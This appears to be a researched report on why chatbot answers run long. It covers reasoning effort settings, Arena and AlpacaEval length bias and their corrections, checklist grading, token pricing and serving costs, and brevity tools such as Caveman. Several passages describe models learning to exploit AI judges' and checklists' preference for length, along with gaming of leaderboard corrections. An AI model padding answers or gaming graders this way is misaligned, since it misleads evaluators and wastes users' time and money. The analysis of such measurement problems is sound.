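| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 ± 16.7 | 89.8 ± 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 ± 28.9 | 99.2 ± 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285.0 ± 39.4 | 278.7 ± 41.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 339.3 ± 50.4 | 340.8 ± 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 426.2 ± 61.5 | 215.0 ± 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 476.2 ± 73.5 | 280.5 ± 56.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 267.3 ± 35.5 | 800.3 ± 78.9 |

Across the 14 pairs, reasoning raised the score for six models and lowered it for eight, with a median change of about half a character. The error ranges overlap in 11 pairs, and the other three, shown in the last three rows, changed in different directions. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote much less on one-line coding tasks and unclear messages, but about the same amount on factual questions. Qwen-Plus went from 120 surplus characters to 1,126 on factual questions.

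Overlapping ranges don't prove that the two modes are equally wordy. Models answered the same questions in both modes, so comparing the answers question by question could reveal smaller differences. Some pairs may also be poor tests. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for instance, may reason whatever the setting, and its two scores are almost identical. More importantly, the questions were so easy that reasoning had little to add. Borisov and colleagues' results make it unlikely that reasoning mode lengthens a typical model's answer to a request for a capital city, but they don't establish whether it lengthens answers to difficult legal or medical questions.

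Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide to the setting that controls how much Claude models reason, says that changing the setting on Claude Fable 5.2 "barely changes how long the model's replies are" and that changing it on Claude Opus 5 doesn't reliably shorten the visible response. For both models, Anthropic recommends asking for a different length in the prompt. The guide gives no measurements, and it lists text responses among the things that effort affects, so the setting may still change response length in some Claude models.

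### How effort settings control reasoning

Developers who used older Claude models had to set a token budget for reasoning. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, newer models instead use *adaptive thinking*, in which the model adjusts how much it reasons, if at all, to its estimate of each request's complexity. A simple factual question may get no reasoning, while a mathematics problem with several steps gets a lot, even in the same conversation.

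An *effort setting* shifts this decision toward more or less reasoning. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the software writes the effort level into the prompt, so the setting works much like a written instruction. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still reasons about problems that are hard enough, though less than at a higher level.

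A model has to learn what "low" and "high" mean. Developers could teach this by including the level in the prompt during training and penalising length more heavily at lower levels, but the guides describe only what the setting does, not how models are trained to follow it.

OpenAI's setting works similarly for developers. Its levels run from "none" to "max", but each model supports only some of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". At any given level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. The reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, so OpenAI suggests that developers new to these models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together.

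On Claude Fable 5.2, most of the capability gained from raising the effort level comes by "high", and the two levels above it bring uneven improvements. Most Claude models default to "high", but Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to "medium", so a developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level gets a lower one. The same level can also mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and advises developers to test them again.

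## Leaderboards, AI judges and checklists that reward length

Before releasing a model, a company usually tests several versions and keeps the one that scores best. If longer answers score higher on the test, a wordier version has an advantage, and users can end up with longer answers even if nothing in training rewarded length. Some tests also serve as training rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that when an AI judge supplies the reward, the chatbot inherits the judge's biases and can learn to produce answers that suit them.

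A test question with one correct result, such as a mathematics problem, gives no credit for extra text. But when a question is open-ended, like "How should I ask my landlord for a repair?", a person or another model has to judge the whole answer, and the answer's length can influence the verdict.

### Votes on Arena

The best-known leaderboard for such answers is Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names.

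According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. The model works as it does for reward models, except that each chatbot gets a single score, its strength β, for all its answers. Arena chooses the strengths that best predict all the votes. If voters like long answers, a chatbot that writes them wins more often and gets a higher strength, and the calculation doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content quality.

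To find out what voters reward, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took 10,000 English conversations from Arena's votes of summer 2024. For each pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which answer was more verbose, which was more concise, which was more confident and so on. They then compared Gemini's picks with the votes:

strength = agreement beyond chance × share of pairs in which Gemini picked one answer

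The result can range from −1 to 1. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and concision −0.09. These preferences are modest. If Gemini had picked an answer in every pair, a score of 0.16 would mean the more verbose answer won 58% of the time, which is within the range that Singhal and colleagues found in their preference data.

The preference also depends on the task. Verbosity scored 0.20 when people asked for song lyrics and 0.16 for CVs and cover letters, but −0.03 for professional emails, where concision scored 0.10. Voters seem to have sensible reasons for at least some of these choices, since a short email saves a busy colleague time. Findeis and colleagues caution that a trait can match the votes without being the reason for them.

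### AI models as judges

Collecting votes takes time and money, so developers often ask a language model to compare the answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The tested model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

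Researchers noticed early that such judges could be superficial. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave human and AI judges deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily a developer could exploit a leaderboard that rewards length. They added one sentence to the prompt, asking a model either to be concise while still giving all the necessary information, or to "answer with as much detail as possible". GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. Some of that difference may be deserved, because a detailed answer can be better, but a developer choosing between these versions by win rate would have released the longer-winded one.

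People can favour long answers about as much as AI judges do. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 conversations from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 compared the same answers. The preference for verbose answers was almost as strong among non-experts (0.37 for both groups) as in GPT-4 Turbo (0.38), and weaker among experts (0.30 and 0.32). They suggest that experts rely less on simple rules of thumb.

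A judge that matches ordinary raters can still be a poor guide to quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures, such as safety, knowledge and following instructions. Newer judges may also have different biases from GPT-4 Turbo's. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise long mathematics solutions, so a developer would need to test a judge on the task at hand before assuming that it favours length.

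### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction based on a hypothetical question: what would the win rate be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's? To answer it, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length and the instruction:

P(judge prefers m) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(Δ ÷ s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

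σ is again the logistic function, and θ_m − θ_b is the difference in strength between model m and baseline b. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x, since a model may do better against the baseline on some instructions than on others.

The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this particular model. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. A lead in length of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a lead of two counts as 0.96, but a lead never counts as more than 1.

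After fitting the regression, the researchers set Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and average the remaining predictions over all the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

Suppose a model is weaker than the baseline, with a strength difference of −0.4, but writes answers that are one standard deviation longer. If φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero, the judge prefers the model 59% of the time. Without the length term, its win rate is 40%.

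The correction makes the prompt trick much less effective, as the win rates before and after it show:

| Model | Asked to be concise | Ordinary prompt | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

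The correction doesn't remove the effect entirely. After it is applied, Claude 2.1 trails the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by about five points with ordinary prompts, but asking Claude for detail closes the gap. The remaining gain could come from leftover bias or from a real improvement in the answers.

The correction also changed the March 2024 leaderboard. That version of GPT-4, whose answers were fairly short, rose 20 places, while a Mistral-based model whose answers were more than twice as long fell eight. Openly released models trained with RLHF lost the most. Dubois and colleagues think the developers of these models may have exploited AlpacaEval's preference for length. The pattern fits that explanation, but the models could also have learned to write long answers from their reward models, without anyone aiming at the leaderboard.

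The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's and Arena's rankings of 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the original judge overvalued length compared with Arena's voters. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because Arena did not yet correct for length.

A statistical correction can also create new ways to cheat. The researchers cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The correction therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty for large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, with almost no effect on honest entries. Another correction, which averages separately over the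 cases where the model's answer is longer and those where it is shorter, was much easier to exploit this way.

### Style control on Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added a similar correction to the votes. Besides length in tokens, it covers the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

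Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one of these features:

z = normalised value of (feature of A − feature of B) ÷ (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens gives a ratio of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Normalising then puts the four features on a comparable scale. The regression estimates the γ coefficients and the models' strengths together, and the leaderboard uses only the strengths.

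Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If z is measured in standard deviations, a lead of one standard deviation in length raises an answer's chance of winning against an equally strong model from 50% to 56%. The same lead in lists raises it to just under 51%. When length was left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of voters' apparent liking for lists seems to arise because answers with lists tend to be longer.

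The correction moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which puzzled many users. Afterwards, they ranked well below it. For Claude 3 Opus, controlling for formatting made more difference than controlling for length, even though length had the larger coefficient. A model's rank depends both on how much voters care about each feature and on how much its style differs from its rivals'.

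Both corrections may remove credit for useful detail. If voters choose longer answers because they cover more, the length coefficient includes the value of that coverage as well as any preference for length itself. The correction then lowers the scores of all models that write long answers, including those whose extra text is useful. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

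In the padding experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time, which suggests that the objection has some merit. Much of Arena's positive coefficient for length may therefore be due to content. The only way to be sure is to vary length at random while holding content constant. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

Another problem with style control is that it uses a single coefficient for every kind of request. Findeis and colleagues' results for emails and song lyrics suggest that the two need different adjustments, possibly with opposite signs. Style control is still useful for comparing models that a reader would ask to write at the same length. The uncorrected ranking is more useful to someone who will use a model with its default settings, because it is closer to what voters liked.

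### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

A company can also enter a version of its model that suits the voters and release a different one. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, a version named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental was competing on Arena, and users noticed that it behaved differently. The site, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference".

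To compare the two versions, Findeis and colleagues gave the public model the requests from the published battles and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare its answers with the experimental version's. On their scale from −1 to 1, the experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity, so it gave the more verbose answer to at least about 97% of the requests. It also scored 0.96 for bold and italic text, and 0.95 for both enthusiasm and actively engaging the user. It scored −0.75 for concision, −0.37 for formal language and −0.14 for following the requested format.

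LMArena then added the public version, which did significantly worse, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That fits the idea that the experimental version's style had won votes. But the two versions differed in so many ways that the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from length.

The Decoder also reports that Singh and colleagues found Meta had privately tested at least 27 models on the site between January and March 2025, compared with 10 for Google and seven for Amazon. Publishing only the best score from many versions can inflate a result by luck alone. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had the same random error, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. If the versions differ in wordiness and voters like wordy answers, this also favors wordier versions.

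### How Arena ranks models now

Arena has since tightened its rules. A company that wants a leaderboard score before its model is public must now confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that the site removes a model if the two differ. Companies may still test several variants anonymously, and they receive conversation data from those tests to help improve their models. If a company then releases one of the variants, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes help correct for luck, but they don't correct for a style chosen to please voters. Under these rules, a company that wants the benefit of a wordy entry must also release the wordy model to its users.

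The ranking still starts from the Bradley–Terry model. The code that LMArena (now Arena) published includes an extension for the style-controlled leaderboards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the leaderboard for search-based answers has defaulted to plain Bradley–Terry scores since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. This exception implies that style control is the default for ordinary text.

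In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer to the list of features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard's version of style control.

Arena uses the same technique against other biases. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into a comparison between two models. In those chats, voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a variable for each tendency so that the regression separates these effects from the models' strength.

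The leaderboard also gives more weight to battles between models that appear less often. A small difference in rank may mean little because each model's score has a margin of error. Arena now gives every model a unique rank and a "rank spread", the best and worst positions that this margin allows.

Two features that Arena added in July 2026 could change how much length matters. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena now ranks models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by voters' preferences. It also introduced AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models trained on millions of votes. Arena says this can place a new model within hours instead of days. But AutoEvals could reproduce the voters' preference for length unless Arena corrects for it.

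### Grading by checklist

Many newer tests avoid asking which answer is better. Instead, an expert lists what a good answer should contain, and an AI grader checks each item. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, works in this way. Physicians wrote its criteria, and each criterion adds or subtracts a set number of points. An answer's score is

points earned ÷ maximum points available

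A checklist can give more points for more important information. Suppose a checklist for the egg question gives five points for each of the two cooking times and one point for each of the other four facts. The ten-word answer earns 10 of 14 points, or 0.71. The 204-word answer earns all 14 and scores 1. It would score the same without its 131 words of pleasantries, repetition and caveats, because the checklist doesn't penalize extra words.

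Whether another sentence is worth adding depends on the expected change in points:

expected gain = p × a − q × b

Here p is the chance that the sentence meets a new criterion worth a points, and q is the chance that it triggers a deduction of b points. If the checklist has no deduction for needless text, a harmless sentence can raise the score but can't lower it. The model answers without access to the checklist, so the safest approach is to include everything that might be on it. A model that can generate ten possible warnings does best to give all ten, even if the expert would have wanted only two.

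Deductions for wrong or dangerous statements limit this strategy, because a careless addition may lose more points than it gains, but they don't limit harmless padding. If the egg checklist also took away three points for needless text, the 204-word answer would score 0.79, while the 73-word version would still score 1. However, the grader would have to recognise needless text, which is harder than checking whether an answer mentions altitude.

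Some tests give credit only if an answer meets every criterion, so a single omission loses all the credit. Suppose a checklist has ten independent items, and more thorough answers raise the chance of covering each one from 90% to 95%. The average score rises by five percentage points if the test gives partial credit, but the share of answers that pass rises from 35% to 60% if they must cover every item.

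Checklists now play a substantial part in model comparisons. Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests into one score. Three of them, which use checklists at least in part, carry 35% of the weight (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). GDP.pdf consists of questions about long documents, and an answer must meet every criterion. FrontierCode 2.0 combines software tests with a checklist and gives no credit if a submission fails any essential check. AA-Briefcase supplements its checklist with comparisons of analysis and presentation, so bloated work could lose points. Artificial Analysis also runs HealthBench but doesn't include it in the index.

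The effect can be stronger when a developer uses a checklist as a training reward. Suppose a chatbot trained with GRPO writes eight answers to a request. Seven earn ten points, and one earns eleven because it includes an extra warning. GRPO scales rewards within each group, so the answer with the warning gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct solution among eight attempts at a mathematics problem. Training therefore strongly reinforces the longer answer, even if the warning helps the reader very little.

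Wang and colleagues include checklist graders among the evaluators whose blind spots a model can learn to exploit. A developer can reduce the pressure towards longer answers by deducting points for needless text or by combining the checklist with a length penalty from preference training. If the penalty is too large, the model may leave out the less valuable items on the list, which for a medical question could include a warning that a particular patient needs.

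## What long answers cost to serve, and who pays

Every token a chatbot writes takes computing time, which somebody has to pay for. Tokens in the answer cost more than tokens in the question because a model reads and writes text differently.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

In the first phase of serving a request, *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt (the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new question) in parallel. For each token it computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to take that token into account when processing later ones. The software stores these in the *KV cache*. In the second phase, *decode*, the model writes the answer one token at a time.

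To generate each token of an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored keys and values from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the chip uses the weights for one token and must then read them again for the next, which leaves its arithmetic units idle. Prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, uses the same weights for many tokens at once and keeps those units busy.

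A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. In prefill, when the model processes the prompt, one reading of the weights can serve 1,000 tokens, which is 0.14 gigabytes per token. Writing 1,000 tokens for a single user takes about 1,000 readings, or 140 gigabytes per token. The difference in cost is significant but much smaller than a thousandfold, because prefill still has to do the arithmetic for every token.

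Providers reduce the amount of data read per token by *batching*. The software reads the weights once to generate the next token of many users' answers, so with 100 users each token's share falls from 140 gigabytes to 1.4. *TD-Pipe* (2025) notes that a very small batch is enough to saturate the hardware during prefill, whereas decode needs a much larger one. In *continuous batching*, which *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes as common, new requests can replace finished ones before the whole batch ends.

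Conversations in a batch can't share reads of the KV cache, because each has its own. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives a cache size of roughly 320 kilobytes per token for a 70-billion-weight model. A conversation of 1,000 tokens adds about a third of a gigabyte of data to read at each decode step. One of 128,000 tokens adds about 40 gigabytes, far more than its 1.4-gigabyte share of the weights, and its cache takes up memory that could have held many shorter conversations.

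The cache grows as the answer does. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of T tokens, the number of stored positions that the chip reads while writing is roughly

P × T + T² ÷ 2

With a 1,000-token prompt, a 500-token answer takes about 625,000 reads of earlier tokens, and a 300-token answer takes about 345,000. Cutting the answer by 40% therefore cuts this part of the work by 45%. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a speed of 62 tokens a second. At that speed, the longer answer takes about eight seconds to write and the shorter one about five.

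Repeated text, such as a system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation, needs prefill only once if the software keeps its keys and values. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) calls this prefix caching. It makes repeated input much cheaper, but the provider has to store the cache, and the chip still reads it at every decode step.

### From tokens to a bill

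Developers who use a model through its programming interface usually pay by the token. Leaving aside charges for tools and for storing text in the cache, the formula is

cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

These were the standard prices in autumn 2026, in dollars per million tokens, from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
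|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |

For all four models, output costs five times as much as new input. Google uses the same ratio for Gemini 3.8 Flash, charging $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output. It counts reasoning as output. GPT-6 Sol's output price rises to $15 when the context is long, which is consistent with the extra work of reading a large cache.

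At $10 per million output tokens, cutting an answer from 500 tokens to 300 saves $0.002, or $2 million over a billion answers.

The share of the bill this saves depends on the rest of the request. With a cached system prompt of 2,000 tokens and a new question of 50, the bill for one answer falls by 36%, from $0.0055 to $0.0035. If the model also writes 1,000 reasoning tokens, the bill falls by only 13%, from $0.0155 to $0.0135.

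An answer also costs money after the model has written it, because it becomes part of the prompt for later turns. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to put text into GPT-6 Sol's cache and $0.20 each time the model reuses it. If the conversation continues for ten more turns, the 200 extra tokens cost about another $0.0009, nearly half of what it cost to write them.

All of these figures are prices, and the provider's own costs may be quite different. OpenAI charges $5 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol when the work can wait, $10 normally and $20 in its Fast mode. Some of that spread probably reflects real costs, since work that can wait can fill gaps in the batches. But Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027 without changing the model. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, says that providers are effectively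 subsidising tokens to attract customers, but price lists can't show whether that is true. A paying customer would therefore save the $2 million, while a company that runs its own chatbot would save whatever it spends to produce those 200 billion tokens.

### Who gains from a longer answer

Suppose output costs a provider $4 per million tokens to produce and sells for $10. A user receives 1,000 answers a month, and the provider shortens each by 200 tokens. The provider's serving cost falls by $0.80 a month. If the user pays by the token, revenue falls by $2, so the provider earns $1.20 less. If the user pays a flat subscription, revenue stays the same and the provider earns $0.80 more.

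Per-token billing gives providers less incentive to write long answers than this suggests, because business customers can add up what a finished task costs and move to another model. If Landymore is right about subsidies, the incentive reverses, because a provider that sells tokens below cost loses money on each extra one.

Subscription plans typically limit how many tokens a customer can use, and more expensive plans have higher limits (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*). Longer answers cost the provider more until the user reaches the limit, but they also make the user reach it sooner, which gives them a reason to upgrade. Some plans combine a subscription with usage charges. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork requires a licence that starts at $30 a month and charges for usage on top, much like Anthropic's plan for large companies, according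 to 张's article *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

A company offering a free chatbot pays to generate every token but receives no payment from users, which favours short answers. Advertising could favour longer conversations, because they give the company more chances to show adverts. Ending an answer with an offer of further help might then bring in enough revenue to cover its cost. This is an inference from the business model rather than a documented practice.

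Some decisions to save tokens are on record. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra "to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries", and presents the lower cost per task as a selling point. The motive is clearly economic, but it concerns the customer's bill, which depends on all the tokens in a task, so the visible answers may be no shorter. Anthropic limited visible text directly, through word limits for Claude Code that were in force for a time.

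There is much less evidence that companies deliberately lengthen answers to sell more tokens. Per-token billing makes this possible, but raters, reward models and leaderboards that favour length would produce long answers even if a company lost money on each one.

### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

One well-known episode seems at first to fit the opposite suspicion, that a company is quietly shortening answers to save money. In November 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting lazy* quotes one who asked for a table and got only the first three lines. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, incomplete answers were a particular problem with code.

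OpenAI (2023) replied from its ChatGPT account on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix. In a follow-up post (reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable), the company added that the model had not changed itself. It said that only some prompts might give worse results, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*).

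OpenAI denied any update after 11 November, but the update on that date could have caused the problem. Some of the complaints were older than the update, though, since The Decoder says users had been complaining for months. The complaints were also anecdotes, and nobody can tell how much the answers shrank without comparing responses to the same requests from before and after.

A company that charges subscribers a flat fee has a financial motive to shorten answers, but that alone doesn't show that it does so deliberately. Answers shortened by an unintended side effect of training would look the same to users. Cutting a table to three rows is also a poor way to save money, since the user will probably ask for the rest, and the model then has to process the whole conversation again.

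### Why Claude Fable 5.1 cost more per task

A task can cost more even after the price per token falls. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the input and output prices at $10 and $50 per million tokens and cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25. Artificial Analysis (2026) then found that the average task on its Intelligence Index cost $3.76 at the highest effort setting, 20% more than the $3.14 for the model's predecessor, Fable 5.

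Artificial Analysis attributes the increase in cost per task to output, since Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. Its figures suggest that the extra output explains most of the increase at best. The cheaper cache saved about $1.40 per task, so at the old cache price a task would have cost $5.16, or $2.02 more than on Fable 5. At a saving of $0.75 per million tokens, $1.40 implies about 1.9 million cached tokens per task, which still cost $0.47. Subtracting that from the actual cost of $3.76 leaves at most $3.29 for output. If output on Fable 5 cost 1.7 times less, it came to at most $1.94, and the extra output accounts for at most about $1.36 of the $2.02.

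If the 1.7 ratio holds for the average task, the extra output accounts for at most about two-thirds of the $2.02. The rest must come from input, probably because a model that takes more steps to finish a task also reprocesses its context more often.

These figures don't show that Fable 5.1 gave longer replies, because total output depends heavily on the effort setting, which mainly governs reasoning and other work. The total ranged from 13.1 million output tokens at the lowest setting to 143.7 million at the highest. The 20% increase applies only to the highest setting. One level down, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task and scored 65 on the index, so a customer switching from Fable 5 at its highest setting, which cost $3.14 and scored 62, could have paid less for better results.

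(The September figures are comparable only with each other. Artificial Analysis now lists Fable 5.1 at $10.85 per task and a score of 50, down from 66, so the set of tasks has evidently changed.)

### How customers responded to token bills in 2026

In spring 2026, some technology companies treated heavy AI use as a sign of a good employee. Meta held an internal competition over token use, and Nvidia's chief executive said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 in tokens. O'Brien reports that this fad, called "tokenmaxxing", was declining by July as costs rose faster than productivity.

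Landymore cites research that put AI spending at the heaviest-using companies at around $7,500 per employee per month. 张 reports that Uber used up its AI coding budget for the whole year by April, then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each tool. Amazon scrapped an internal leaderboard after employees used up computing power to raise their rank. Other companies moved simple tasks to cheaper models or bought software that chooses a model for each request. The price per token was falling, but bills rose because coding agents call a model many times for a single task.

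For *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, Cox (2026) obtained a recording of a meeting at the consulting firm Accenture, where a manager said that non-engineers accounted for much of the firm's token use. One cause was converting PDFs into slides. Cox also reports that GitHub, the code-hosting company, had begun charging customers by the token instead of charging a flat fee.

Most of these measures limit how often people use a model, or which model they use. A free add-on called Caveman is meant to shorten what the model writes by instructing coding assistants to answer in clipped phrases. Text such as the notes that accompany code changes stays in normal English. Hackaday's *So expensive a caveman can do it* (2026) quotes part of the tool's motto: "Caveman say what need saying. Then stop." 404 Media's *Companies Are Making Claude and Codex Talk Like Cavemen* reported that, according to the tool's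 creator, its users included developers at OpenAI, Nvidia and GitHub. It also reported that a senior OpenAI employee had added support for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

### What Caveman saves

In the project's own benchmark, Caveman reduced the average answer from 1,214 tokens to 294. Tessl, a site that distributes such add-ons, lists an average saving of 65%, with a range of 22% to 87%. The 65% averages the savings on individual prompts, while total tokens fell by 76% because the longest answers shrank most. According to pantheon-org's *juliusbrussee-caveman*, the test used ten developer tasks and took the median of three attempts at each, with and without Caveman. Because the test made only that comparison, it doesn't show how much a plain request for brevity would have saved.

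The software company Elastic reports a similar reduction of 64% for its own version. When asked to list a user's search indices, the chatbot answered in 14 tokens instead of 107. Its answer to a request for recent support tickets shrank by only 35%, presumably because most of that answer was data.

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, tested the style but not the tool itself, and measured savings in money instead of tokens. They told eight models to drop articles, prepositions and other small words from their answers to school mathematics, science and yes-or-no questions. Average cost fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model they call GPT-5.4 became cheaper on only two of five sets of questions, because most of its billed output was hidden reasoning. That label may be wrong, since the version name in their price list belongs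 to the original GPT-5. The savings are probably overstated, because the comparison answers came from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences.

Removing the small words from the question raised the cost of using Haiku 4.5. The model received about 16 fewer input tokens per question but wrote about 10 more output tokens. Its output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, so the saving on input covered only about three of the extra output tokens.

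Shorter answers would save little on coding agents, which have the highest costs. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, analysed the bills for 2,848 runs of Claude Code. Writing text to the cache and reading it back made up about 80% of the cost, and the output they could measure made up 10.4%. The average run read 117,000 cached tokens, wrote 12,000 to the cache and generated about 715. At Claude's prices, the generated tokens cost as much as 3,600 tokens of new input, while the cache reads and writes cost as much as 26,700.

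If Caveman cut all of that output by 65%, the bill would fall by about 7%. The actual saving would be smaller, because the output also includes commands to tools, which an agent can't write in caveman style. Savings could be larger in long sessions, where output made up 18% of the reconstructed cost.

Weinberger and Hozez tested Caveman only on seven made-up text samples, not on billed tasks, but their results for another kind of compression show that removing text doesn't always lower the bill. One tool removed 38% of the text that the agent received from other programs, and the average bill rose by 6.8%. An agent that lacks something it needs may search again or take extra turns, and every turn sends the whole conversation through the model again.

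## How developers and users set the length

People want shorter answers for reasons besides cost, and they often want longer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have written general guidance on how much their models should write. Developers adjust the length for their own products, and users ask for the length or detail they need in a particular conversation.

### Length in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. The announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), lists response length with tone and personality as part of a model's behaviour. The draft had a section headed "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits".

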